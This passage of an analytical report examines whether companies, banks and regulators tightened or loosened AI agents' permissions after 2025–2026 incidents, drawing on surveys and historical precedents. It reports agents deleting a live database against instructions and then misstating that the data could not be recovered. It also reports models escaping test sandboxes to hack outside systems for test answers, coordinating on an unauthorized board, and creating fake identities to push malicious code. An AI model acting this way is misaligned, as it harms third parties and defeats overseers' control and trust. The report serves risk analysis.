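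Caylent's headline finding was that 98% of respondents would let agents make changes in production by themselves under certain conditions. The question was hard to answer otherwise, because the only alternative was that no safeguard would ever be enough. When asked how an agent should handle an incident, only 8.5% preferred to let it do everything and have people review the work afterward. The most popular choice, at 30.5%, was for the agent to raise an alert and a person to decide what to do. Objections to agents also remained, with respondents naming security teams as the biggest internal obstacle.

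The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, a security company. At 65% of their organizations, agents had acted outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organization (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Almost all respondents (94%) were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set up agents with least privilege. Companies had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent pilots, and security was a major factor in almost half of those cases, or roughly one in seven of all pilots. These were individual projects, so they do not count as reversals of permission for agents in general, but they show that loosening has not been universal.

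The largest survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covered 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The consulting firm Avanade probably sponsored it, since its chief executive commented on the results. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54% to 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could either act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. But the types included predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which follows fixed scripts and was common long before AI agents. Most respondents (87%) wanted faster approval of AI projects, and most of those also wanted more effective controls.

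### Why the answers range from 14% to 98%

Smaller or narrower surveys suggest companies are more cautious. Darktrace, which sells AI for network defense, surveyed security professionals about AI in their security operations. Only 14% said it could take some corrective actions by itself, while 70% said it could act with human approval. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) found that 84% of 100 security chiefs thought agents should do first-level security work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully.

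The software company Riverbed found a similar reluctance in IT operations. Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) says 77% "require" human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, says 77% "hesitate" to let AI act without approval. These claims differ because a company that hesitates can still let AI act without approval.

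| Survey | What the answer measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | AI can take some security actions by itself today | 14% |
| Strike48 | Ready to automate first-level security work fully | 22% |
| Illumio | Comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised | 29% |
| Vanson Bourne | AI acts without routine review, including older automation | 54% to 59% |
| Caylent | Agents run autonomously in production, with or without guardrails | 59.5% |
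| Illumio | AI does something that needed approval a year ago | 70% |
| Caylent | Would allow unattended production changes under some conditions | 98% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. The share is lower when a question names a more specific action, or asks what a company does now instead of what it might allow. Results also depend on who responds. Docker, a software company, found that 60% of organizations had agents in production, almost the same as Caylent's figure, but acknowledged that its results reflected the companies furthest ahead in adoption, not the average company. Within Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives thought their AI had high autonomy, a higher share than among respondents in other roles.

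Estimates of how often agents cause trouble vary for similar reasons. EMA's figure was 65%, and Illumio's was 76% for any AI-related security issue or warning sign. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 95% of companies had encountered insider risk from AI agents, based on a survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix. AAP reported 98% for "disruptive" incidents in a survey whose respondents were all running live agents and which was supported by Rubrik, a seller of data recovery. If nearly every company has had an incident by these definitions and most are still expanding their use of agents, a typical incident is clearly not enough to make a company reverse that expansion.

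The sponsors' interests affect which results reach the headline. Illumio sells a way to limit what AI can reach, and it emphasized in its survey that companies had given AI too much authority. Caylent sells help with deploying agents safely, and it reported that companies were eager to deploy them once they had safeguards. Rubrik benefits if customers believe that failures are inevitable and that recovery matters most. Anthropic had a reason to show that people were poor reviewers, because it was about to replace their approval with its own classifier. The numbers may still be accurate, but all of these companies would have had less reason to publicize a dull result.

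### A starting point for the forecast

Illumio's 29% is the best starting point for estimating how many companies let AI change live systems unattended. It concerns a specific and consequential action, and its sample is more than five times the size of Caylent's. Its main weakness is that respondents reported what they were comfortable with, which companies often take a long time to put into practice.

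Of the 56% of Illumio respondents who were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier, 47% said they permitted autonomous AI actions in production. That is 26% of the whole sample. Some of the other respondents presumably permitted them too, but the actions could have been minor. Darktrace's 14% is a better measure of current practice, though only in security operations. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that about 25% of large companies let AI make at least some consequential changes to live systems without approval, with a plausible range of 15% to 35%. The range is a judgment from surveys that asked different questions, so it has no stated confidence level.

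The true figure could be higher if managers don't know what their staff have allowed. In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and Claude Code's records show how easily a programmer can turn off the prompts. Executives' predictions are a weaker basis for a forecast. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (August 2026) found that 61% of surveyed leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, but cloud customers were usually too optimistic about even the next twelve months.

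Claude Code's records would be the best way to follow the trend from here, because Anthropic can repeat the same measurements. However, the default changed in August 2026 so that the agent works without asking for approval unless the programmer chooses to be asked, which makes earlier figures on auto-approve hard to compare with later ones.

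## The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, and who tightened control

An agent with access to live systems can do damage during ordinary work, without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application, but by then had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Afterwards the agent told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data.

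Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized. The company started automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and announced a mode in which the agent could plan changes but not make them. Lemkin's ban had been only an instruction to the model, like Summer Yue's request that OpenClaw confirm before acting on her email. A separate test database restricts what the agent can reach, so it protects the live one even if the agent ignores its instructions. But in September 2025, within about two months of the accident, Replit also let the agent work unattended for longer, releasing a version that it said could run for up to 200 minutes.

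Amazon's case is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour service interruption the previous December. Some customers in mainland China used the affected service to track their cloud spending. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete part of the system and rebuild it. Amazon called this user error because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame the permissions instead of the agent. But the two accounts are compatible, since Kiro could delete only what the engineer's access allowed. After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

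In March the Financial Times reported that, after several outages at Amazon's online store, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve changes they had made with AI. Amazon disputed the link to AI, saying that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the faulty code. If the newspaper was right, Amazon brought back human approval for a whole kind of work, a stricter condition than Replit's. The rule may also be harder to maintain, because Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. If they produce many more changes, the senior engineers may end up approving them as automatically as Claude Code's users approved commands.

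### The summer 2026 incidents

The incidents that got the most attention happened in AI developers' own tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes their aim as retrieving the answers to a test. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. About 1,200 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 joined the attack.

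Other disclosures followed within three weeks. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organizations' systems. Meta said on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Days later, researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had left its test environment to look up answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

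Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and counted six that were part of its three incidents, or about one in 23,500. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs in AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents got it through a configuration error, and AISI counted a broader range of actions. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a company's agent would misbehave at work, because in both cases the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models.

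Fortune (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's account, none of the affected organizations had detected the intrusions before being told. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found nothing else of similar severity. Few companies keep or search records of their agents' work on that scale, so an ordinary company might never learn of a similar incident or tighten its rules in response.

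These tests measured hacking ability, and most companies never ask an agent to hack. They still matter to a bank or retailer because the models pursued an assigned goal in ways their developers had not intended. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing technology company Starkey, warned in TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. An agent that restarts servers could do that without leaving the systems it has permission to use.

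### What the AI developers withdrew

Anthropic paused some of its work and resumed most of it within weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 31, says the company paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models by outside parties and, briefly, its own cybersecurity evaluations. It also paused higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk exercises were still paused.

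The work resumed under new controls. In Anthropic's own evaluations, an automated classifier now checks whether a model is trying to leave its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must, by default, run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access and check that setting before each one. They must also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside its limits. Like the market access rule, these controls do not depend on the program's cooperation. Anthropic did not apply the testers' rules to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards.

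Some of the measures in that announcement began before the summer incidents. Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during a company-wide effort that began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases or pausing some work, but that neither was stopping.

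In October Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This went further than the August rules, which had covered only cybersecurity evaluations and allowed for exceptions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic cut the access even though it said the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the summer's incidents.

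Anthropic therefore withdrew a permission over cases it considered minor, likely in part because it lost fairly little by doing so. A tester can often replace a real website with a copy, though the results may be less informative about how the model behaves on the open web. A customer who needs an agent to book flights can't use a copy instead. AISI also no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

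### Outside agents in bank customers' accounts

Banks faced agents they had neither bought nor approved. Suppose a customer gives her personal agent her bank username and password and asks it to pay a bill. The bank sees a correct password but may not be able to tell whether she is logging in herself, her agent is following her instructions, her agent is doing something she never requested, or a thief is using the account.

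Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios in October 2026, that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, added Wells Fargo to the banks restricting or blocking such agents, but he drew on the Axios report, so his article is not independent confirmation. Mills relied mainly on unnamed sources, who said that some agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. She gave no figures for accounts or losses. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, which suggests that its block was at least partly preventive.

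Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent that compares interest rates could move a customer's savings to a competitor. The sources did not mention this motive, and the security problem is real whether or not the motive influenced the banks.

Most banks' guidelines already required customers to log in themselves, so the agents never had the banks' permission. The blocks resemble what happened after the fines for unrecorded messages, when banks began enforcing a rule that employees had been ignoring. According to Mills, most banks have also authorized read-only access or are moving toward it, which would let an agent see a customer's balance but not move money. Banks already allow this for budgeting apps such as Quicken, but it would loosen the rules for agents that had no approved way to access accounts.

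Wider access probably depends on better identification. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, told Daly that banks were right to limit agents until the agents could carry verifiable credentials. Under the system he proposes, a customer would hold a verifiable digital identity, like an electronic driver's license. Her agent would show the bank that she had authorized it to perform specific tasks within set limits, such as paying bills of up to $500. The bank could verify and record the authorization.

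FIDO is helping to develop such credentials, so Shikiar has an interest in their adoption. They would address the banks' stated difficulty, but they would not stop an agent from paying the wrong $400 bill. They are also far from universal. The European Union has told member states to issue digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and the European Commission doubts that all of them will meet the deadline. The United States leaves identity rules to the states, and Daly lists only six that offer mobile licenses.

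### Limits on banks' own agents

Banks had more choice over the agents they had developed themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 23, 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized banks were limiting these agents in response to the OpenAI incident, and that several had set up internal teams to examine their systems. Reuters named none of its sources, and the number of sources for each measure varied.

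| Reported measure | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limit what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and get better at stopping harmful activity | Four |
| Restrict agents' credentials and the activities and systems open to them | Two |
| Keep test environments apart from the systems used in daily banking | Two |
| Limit how long agents can keep working | One |
| Keep passwords and records out of agents' reach | One |
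| Prepare to keep operating if an agent has to be shut down | One |

The evidence for narrower reach is therefore stronger than the evidence for shorter running times, which comes from one person. One source also said that the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. That might mean that a bank stopped a project, or only that discussing one became more difficult. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, so the report shows that some tightened control but not that most did.

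The shutdown plans may matter most later. A bank can switch an agent off after an accident if it can still do the agent's work some other way. Capital One had little such fallback when it was breached, because it had already shut most of its data centers. A shutdown plan makes a pause easier, but it may also make managers more comfortable giving the agent more work.

Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, the association of auditors and security managers, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls on agents when it updates a model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or gives an agent a broader mandate, and examine the riskier changes more closely. Auditors normally test individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorization. With agents, he said, they must test the whole sequence of actions, including unexpected ones. An agent's steps could each pass inspection but together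 produce a result that nobody wanted.

### What regulators asked for

On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had fined Capital One after its breach, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for the examiners who inspect national banks. The title uses the government's new term for AI, which comes from a recent executive order and does not refer to anything more advanced. The guide covers ordinary business such as payments, lending decisions and customer service.

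The guide has 16 components, including cybersecurity, testing and outside suppliers. One covers controls that keep a person "in the loop" or "on the loop." Usually, a person in the loop approves an action before the system carries it out, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. The guide therefore allows for forms of human control other than approving each action. OCC (2026) also says that agents can help banks serve customers faster and more consistently.

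Bank examiners are to look harder at uses of AI where a failure would do more harm. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how much human oversight there is, with less weight on the system's technical sophistication. On that basis, a simple agent that can send money without approval would need stronger controls than an advanced one that only drafts reports for staff.

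The guide is also mild. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it sets no new expectations for banks. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, noted that it is not legally binding but that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. The guide came after the October blocks, so it can't have caused them. A firmer measure is possible, since OCC (2026) said in April that banking agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. However, that request may not lead to rules. The CFTC went further by proposing rules for automated trading, but then abandoned them.

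CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published advice on agents in May 2026, before the summer incidents. They urged organizations to start with low-risk tasks, give agents only the access they need, and keep human approval for actions with serious consequences. The advice is voluntary, and most organizations in EMA's survey would have had to tighten their agents' permissions to follow it.

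### Rules that name an accountable person

Some rules hold a particular person responsible without requiring that person to approve each action. Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has made named managers responsible for the main areas of a bank's business. Regulators can penalize a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, and the regime makes no exception for decisions made by software. The EU's AI Act instead requires organizations that use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most coding agents would fall outside that duty.

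Rules that make a manager answerable for an agent's mistakes still allow the manager to let the agent process thousands of payments overnight. But they give the manager a personal reason to insist on limits first, so they could slow loosening. They could also speed loosening up once outside auditors start certifying agents, because a certificate could shield managers from blame, as with FedRAMP.

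Courts may assign responsibility to developers as well. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A ruling against OpenAI could lead suppliers to restrict their agents for every customer. But OpenAI was itself running the agents involved in the attack, as part of a test, so even a clear ruling might not settle who is liable when a customer's agent causes harm.

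### Companies that kept loosening

Outside banking and the AI developers' own tests, the best-documented changes after July gave agents more autonomy. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many Claude Code customers two weeks after disclosing its three incidents. It extended the plan to most of its other apps about two weeks after the report that it had cut web access in its evaluations. Anthropic was therefore removing approval prompts for customers while withdrawing a permission from models in its tests. It could defend both decisions, since auto mode still checks risky actions and the evaluations had run without the usual safeguards.

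Surveys do not yet show how other companies reacted. The four large company surveys may predate the incidents. The practitioner survey by Salerno and colleagues is the most likely to reflect them, but it had no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether news of the incidents made its respondents cautious.

Other companies probably tightened or loosened permissions without announcing it, as they did with chatbots. Banks attract more coverage because a fault in their systems can affect millions of people's money.

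### How the responses classify so far

| Response | Began | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replit separates test and live databases | July 2025 | Added condition |
| Amazon requires peer review for access to live systems | After December 2025 | Added condition |
| Anthropic stops cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Summer 2026 | Pause, then added conditions |
| Anthropic cuts live web access in internal evaluations | By October 2026 | Withdrawal, too recent to call a pause or a reversal |
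| Banks block outside agents from customer accounts | By October 2026 | Enforcement of an existing rule, with read-only access spreading |
| Banks limit their own agents | By November 2026 | Added condition |

None of these responses withdrew permission for agents altogether. Anthropic's web cut-off can't count as a reversal before October 2028, and a few months is also too short to tell whether the limits at banks will last. The source who described a chilling effect might have given a different account by the following spring.

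Five months is also too short to rule out stronger measures. The SEC adopted Regulation SCI more than four years after the flash crash. The Pentagon banned drives because of a worm, and two years after the worm it responded to a different threat by disabling copying from its secret network.

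## What the cases have in common and where agents differ

Organizations have had years, and in some cases decades, to respond to incidents involving earlier technologies. The table treats each technology as a whole.

| Case | Main objection | Pressure to loosen | What answered the objection | Worst incident | Outcome | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | An outside firm holds the data | Quick access to servers | Certification, shared responsibility | Capital One breach, 2019 | Added condition | Customers, a bank regulator |
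| Personal phones | Company data on devices it doesn't own | Executives and staff wanted them | Device management, work containers | Unrecorded messages at banks | Added condition | Regulators, employers |
| Connected apps | Standing access to other systems | Staff could connect them in a click | Little, beyond stricter defaults and monitoring | Drift thefts, 2025 | Added condition, with pauses for some products | Suppliers |
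| ChatGPT | Confidential data leaves the company | Staff and executives wanted it | Business contracts, private portals | Samsung's leaks, 2023 | Reversal at Samsung, later lifted | Employers |
| OpenClaw | Full access to a user's computer | Staff wanted it | Nothing yet; narrower versions in testing | Deletion of Summer Yue's email, 2026 | Too recent to classify | Employers, Chinese authorities |
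| USB drives | Malware | Troops and ships had to move files | Scanning, approved drives | Agent.btz, 2008 | Pause, then added conditions | US Strategic Command |
| Office macros | Malware | Routine office work | Trusted folders, signatures | Repeated use in ransomware attacks | Added condition | Microsoft |
| Automated trading | Errors too fast for people to stop | Speed | Automatic limits, price bands | Flash crash, 2010; Knight's loss, 2012 | Added condition | SEC |

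All eight cases led to some change, and five ended in added conditions. The US military paused its use of USB drives before adding conditions, Samsung reversed its permission for chatbots and later restored it, and the OpenClaw bans are too recent to classify.

These cases were chosen with knowledge of how they turned out, so the count gives a biased base rate. The list includes cloud computing, personal phones, connected apps and chatbots because organizations accepted them despite objections, and USB drives, macros and automated trading because somebody later limited them. It has no technologies that companies refused and then forgot, which would have left little record. The rows also differ in scale, since the Samsung row covers one company and the cloud row covers thousands.

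The count of reversals changes again if a forecaster tracks narrower permissions. It then includes the end of naked access, the block on one-click macros, the TikTok bans, the limits on flash drives in the Air Force, and the limits on copying from the US military's secret network. In each case, the organization kept the technology but gave up one of its riskier uses. The equivalent for AI agents might be companies keeping a lasting ban on running agents without any permission checks while still giving them a great deal of work.

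### Why objections lost force

Competition loosened controls most clearly in automated trading, where a broker's checks added microseconds of delay that high-frequency traders wanted to avoid. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts similar pressure on human approval of AI. They argue that if a person has to review every action, either the reviewer will end up approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor will win.

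The most careless firm does not always win. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the cautious Waymo outlasted two rivals in self-driving cars: Cruise, which lost its license, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Competition also does little to explain why companies let employees use their own phones for work, because IBM saved no money by allowing it.

Better controls are a good explanation for why companies accepted smartphones. Gartner dropped its advice against the iPhone once Apple had announced features for corporate customers. But they can't explain why most companies started using the cloud, because those companies were using it before they had rules for approving it. Samsung waited almost three years to accept the business version of ChatGPT, so an organization can keep a restriction long after a better control becomes available.

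Unapproved use forced organizations to make decisions about phones, connected apps and chatbots. It had little to do with naked access, which brokers arranged openly, or with macros, which companies already allowed. Unapproved use puts pressure on an employer to either enforce a rule or change it, but doesn't determine which. The Air Force, for example, kept a ban that people disobeyed daily.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation, that repeated success makes a known risk seem acceptable. She calls this the normalization of deviance and developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. They added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as tolerable, according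 to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In Vaughan's words, quoted by the University of Chicago Press, each deviation was "redefined as an acceptable risk." Before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers. The shuttle launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

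Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure, though she had expected to find managers breaking rules to meet a schedule. A company could likewise follow a careful procedure for giving agents more autonomy and still give them more than is safe.

Johann Rehberger, whose essay Willison (2025) quotes, thinks this is already happening with AI. He says companies let a model's output trigger consequential actions, nothing goes wrong, and they gradually drop human review. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." The survey by Salerno and colleagues offers some support, since about a third of the practitioners paid less attention to requests after an agent had proved reliable.

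Among the earlier cases, Vaughan's explanation best fits Snowflake's customers, who kept using passwords alone for years after a safer login was available. It fits Knight less well, because nobody there seems to have weighed the risk of leaving the Power Peg code on its servers for nine years and accepted it. It fits cloud computing worst, because years of success hardly reduced worry about security.

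The explanation is also hard to test, because an organization that correctly learns from a good record that a risk is small will behave in the same way. The difference is whether the record could have revealed the danger. Launches in milder weather were little evidence that a launch at 36°F would be safe, and a year without a successful prompt injection is little evidence of security if nobody has seriously tried one. A disaster doesn't reliably end the habit either. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing, and the investigators, who included Vaughan, reached findings similar to those on Challenger.

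### Which limits lasted

Every technology in the table offered convenience or speed, including those that ended up under strict limits. Comparing particular limits that lasted with ones that did not is a more useful way to see what helps a limit survive the pressure for convenience or speed.

| Limit | One authority could enforce it | Visible harm | Cheap substitute | Binding rule | How long it lasted |
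|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No naked access to stock markets | Yes | Not when the SEC proposed it | Yes | Yes | At least 14 years |
| No copying from the US military's secret network by default | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | At least 15 years |
| No one-click macros in internet files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Since 2022 |
| No TikTok on government work phones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | More than two years |
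| No chatbots in Samsung's device division | Yes | Partly | Partly, its own model | Yes | Up to 37 months |
| No removable drives in the US military | Yes | Yes | Not for troops in the field | Yes | 15 months |
| No Zoom in New York City schools | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 33 days |

Each of the seven limits had a single authority that could enforce it, and all but the macro block were binding rules. Both features may be necessary, or nearly so, but they can't explain why some limits lasted and others did not. Visible harm doesn't explain it either, since governments banned TikTok because they feared future harm, and the SEC proposed to end naked access before the flash crash.

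Whether people had an easy substitute best explains whether a restriction lasted. Traders could send orders through a broker's filters, accountants could move a spreadsheet to a trusted folder, and officials could usually watch TikTok on another phone. New York's teachers had no service that worked as well as Zoom, and the ban on it ended after 33 days. The military's secret network doesn't fit this pattern. Its restriction has lasted even though the military acknowledged in the original order that it could delay missions. The military can tolerate delays that would drive away a company's customers, and it grants exceptions to the restriction.

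Seven hand-picked limits can only suggest a pattern. Knowing that people put up with a substitute also makes it easy to conclude that the substitute was little trouble. The table leaves out fines because they mostly led to conditions, as fines over bankers' unrecorded messages did.

If the pattern holds for agents, companies will keep limits that let them get nearly the same work done. Replit's separation of test databases from live ones seems likely to last, because a programmer loses very little by it. A rule that a person must approve every action seems much less likely to last, because employees have to spend more time on approvals as the agent does more work.

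### Where AI agents differ

There are strong reasons to doubt that these precedents apply to agents. A cloud server stores what customers put on it, and a macro or trading program runs instructions that somebody wrote in advance. Even Knight's software did what its code specified. An agent, by contrast, chooses its actions, makes intermediate plans and may delegate work to other agents (Shajari, 2026, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*). Companies give broad access to employees, who also choose what to do, but employees have professional judgment and a career to lose. Agents are therefore harder to predict than ordinary software and harder to deter than people, and the controls that organizations developed for either may not work on them.

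A permission can also become unsafe while the agent stays the same. Suppose a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and then lets it trade on its own. If prices start to swing violently, the tests no longer justify the permission. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. If the company lowers the trading limit and moves from version 41 to version 42, a checkpoint rejects any order still waiting under version 41. He tested this only with simulated trading, and it works only if the company notices that conditions have changed.

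Agents are also open to prompt injection. Office macros carried a similar danger, but a macro is a distinct piece of code that Office can refuse to run while still displaying the document. A malicious instruction in an email is plain text like the rest of the message, so software can't simply block it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists defending against prompt injection among the work model developers still have to do.

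Speed makes these problems worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international assessment that found people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents go wrong. The report also warns of failures that arise between organizations. A company that runs every agent in its claims department can change or stop any of them. But if its agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the company controls only one of the two, and on the open internet it may not know who controls the other. Automated trading was also fast and prone to failures between organizations, but every order passed through a regulated firm, which had to apply the limits.

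Many companies' agents also run on a few underlying models, so their failures may coincide. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. That averages one failure a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten years without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. If they all come from a single shared flaw, that chance is 99%, but a failure hits all 1,000 companies at once. A clean record is therefore much less reassuring when the companies share a flaw.

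The situation is between these extremes, because companies use several models and give them different tools and permissions. The Drift thefts are a partial precedent, since one supplier's stolen tokens exposed more than 700 organizations and companies still kept their connected apps. But those thieves copied data, and companies might well react differently if agents at 700 of them made the same destructive mistake in one afternoon.

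Greater ability also doesn't guarantee consistent work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explains that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any of them, which makes it nearly useless for unattended work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. The more capable models released since those tests may be more consistent, but higher benchmark scores alone would not show that.

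### How the same differences could speed loosening

Some of these differences also make agents easier to accept. A USB drive was as easy to infect in 2010 as in 2008, but suppliers can improve an agent every few months and deliver the improvement to all their customers. A shared model can therefore spread repairs as widely as flaws. A manager who has good reason to refuse an agent may have a much weaker reason a year later.

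Agents work fast, so a person who checks everything they do soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Agents' ability to choose actions can also widen their access. Sehgal told TechNadu that developers often give agents broad permissions because they can't predict every action an agent may need to take. This is less of a problem with a macro, because its author knows which files it has to open.

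Agents also need less preparation than most earlier business software. AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper argues that AI fits easily into existing work because people can use it much as a lawyer uses a paralegal. Millions of people already use it, often against company policy, and hardly any of them would have used the statistical prediction tools of the 2010s without permission.

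These differences make it more likely that companies will loosen permissions further and faster than they did with earlier technologies, and that the worst failure will be more severe than any in the table. Forecasters who rely on the eight cases should therefore widen their ranges in both directions, and not just assume that agents will meet more resistance.

### Whether high-stakes work will be slow to change

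Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into products, and people using those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

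They attribute much of the delay to safety concerns. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often a sign that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Organizations also take time to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around production lines, nearly 40 years after the first central power station.

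The AI Futures Project replies that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious customers, whereas the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Some hospitals have also adopted AI quickly. In beSpacific's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, a pathologist writes that their medical center had introduced too many generative AI products to count, none of which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved for medical use.

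The critics' answers weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organizations will be slow to adopt AI more than their claim that organizations will be slow to give it authority. The critics have shown that professionals will use AI for important work without waiting for their institutions, but not that hospitals let it prescribe drugs without supervision. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment.

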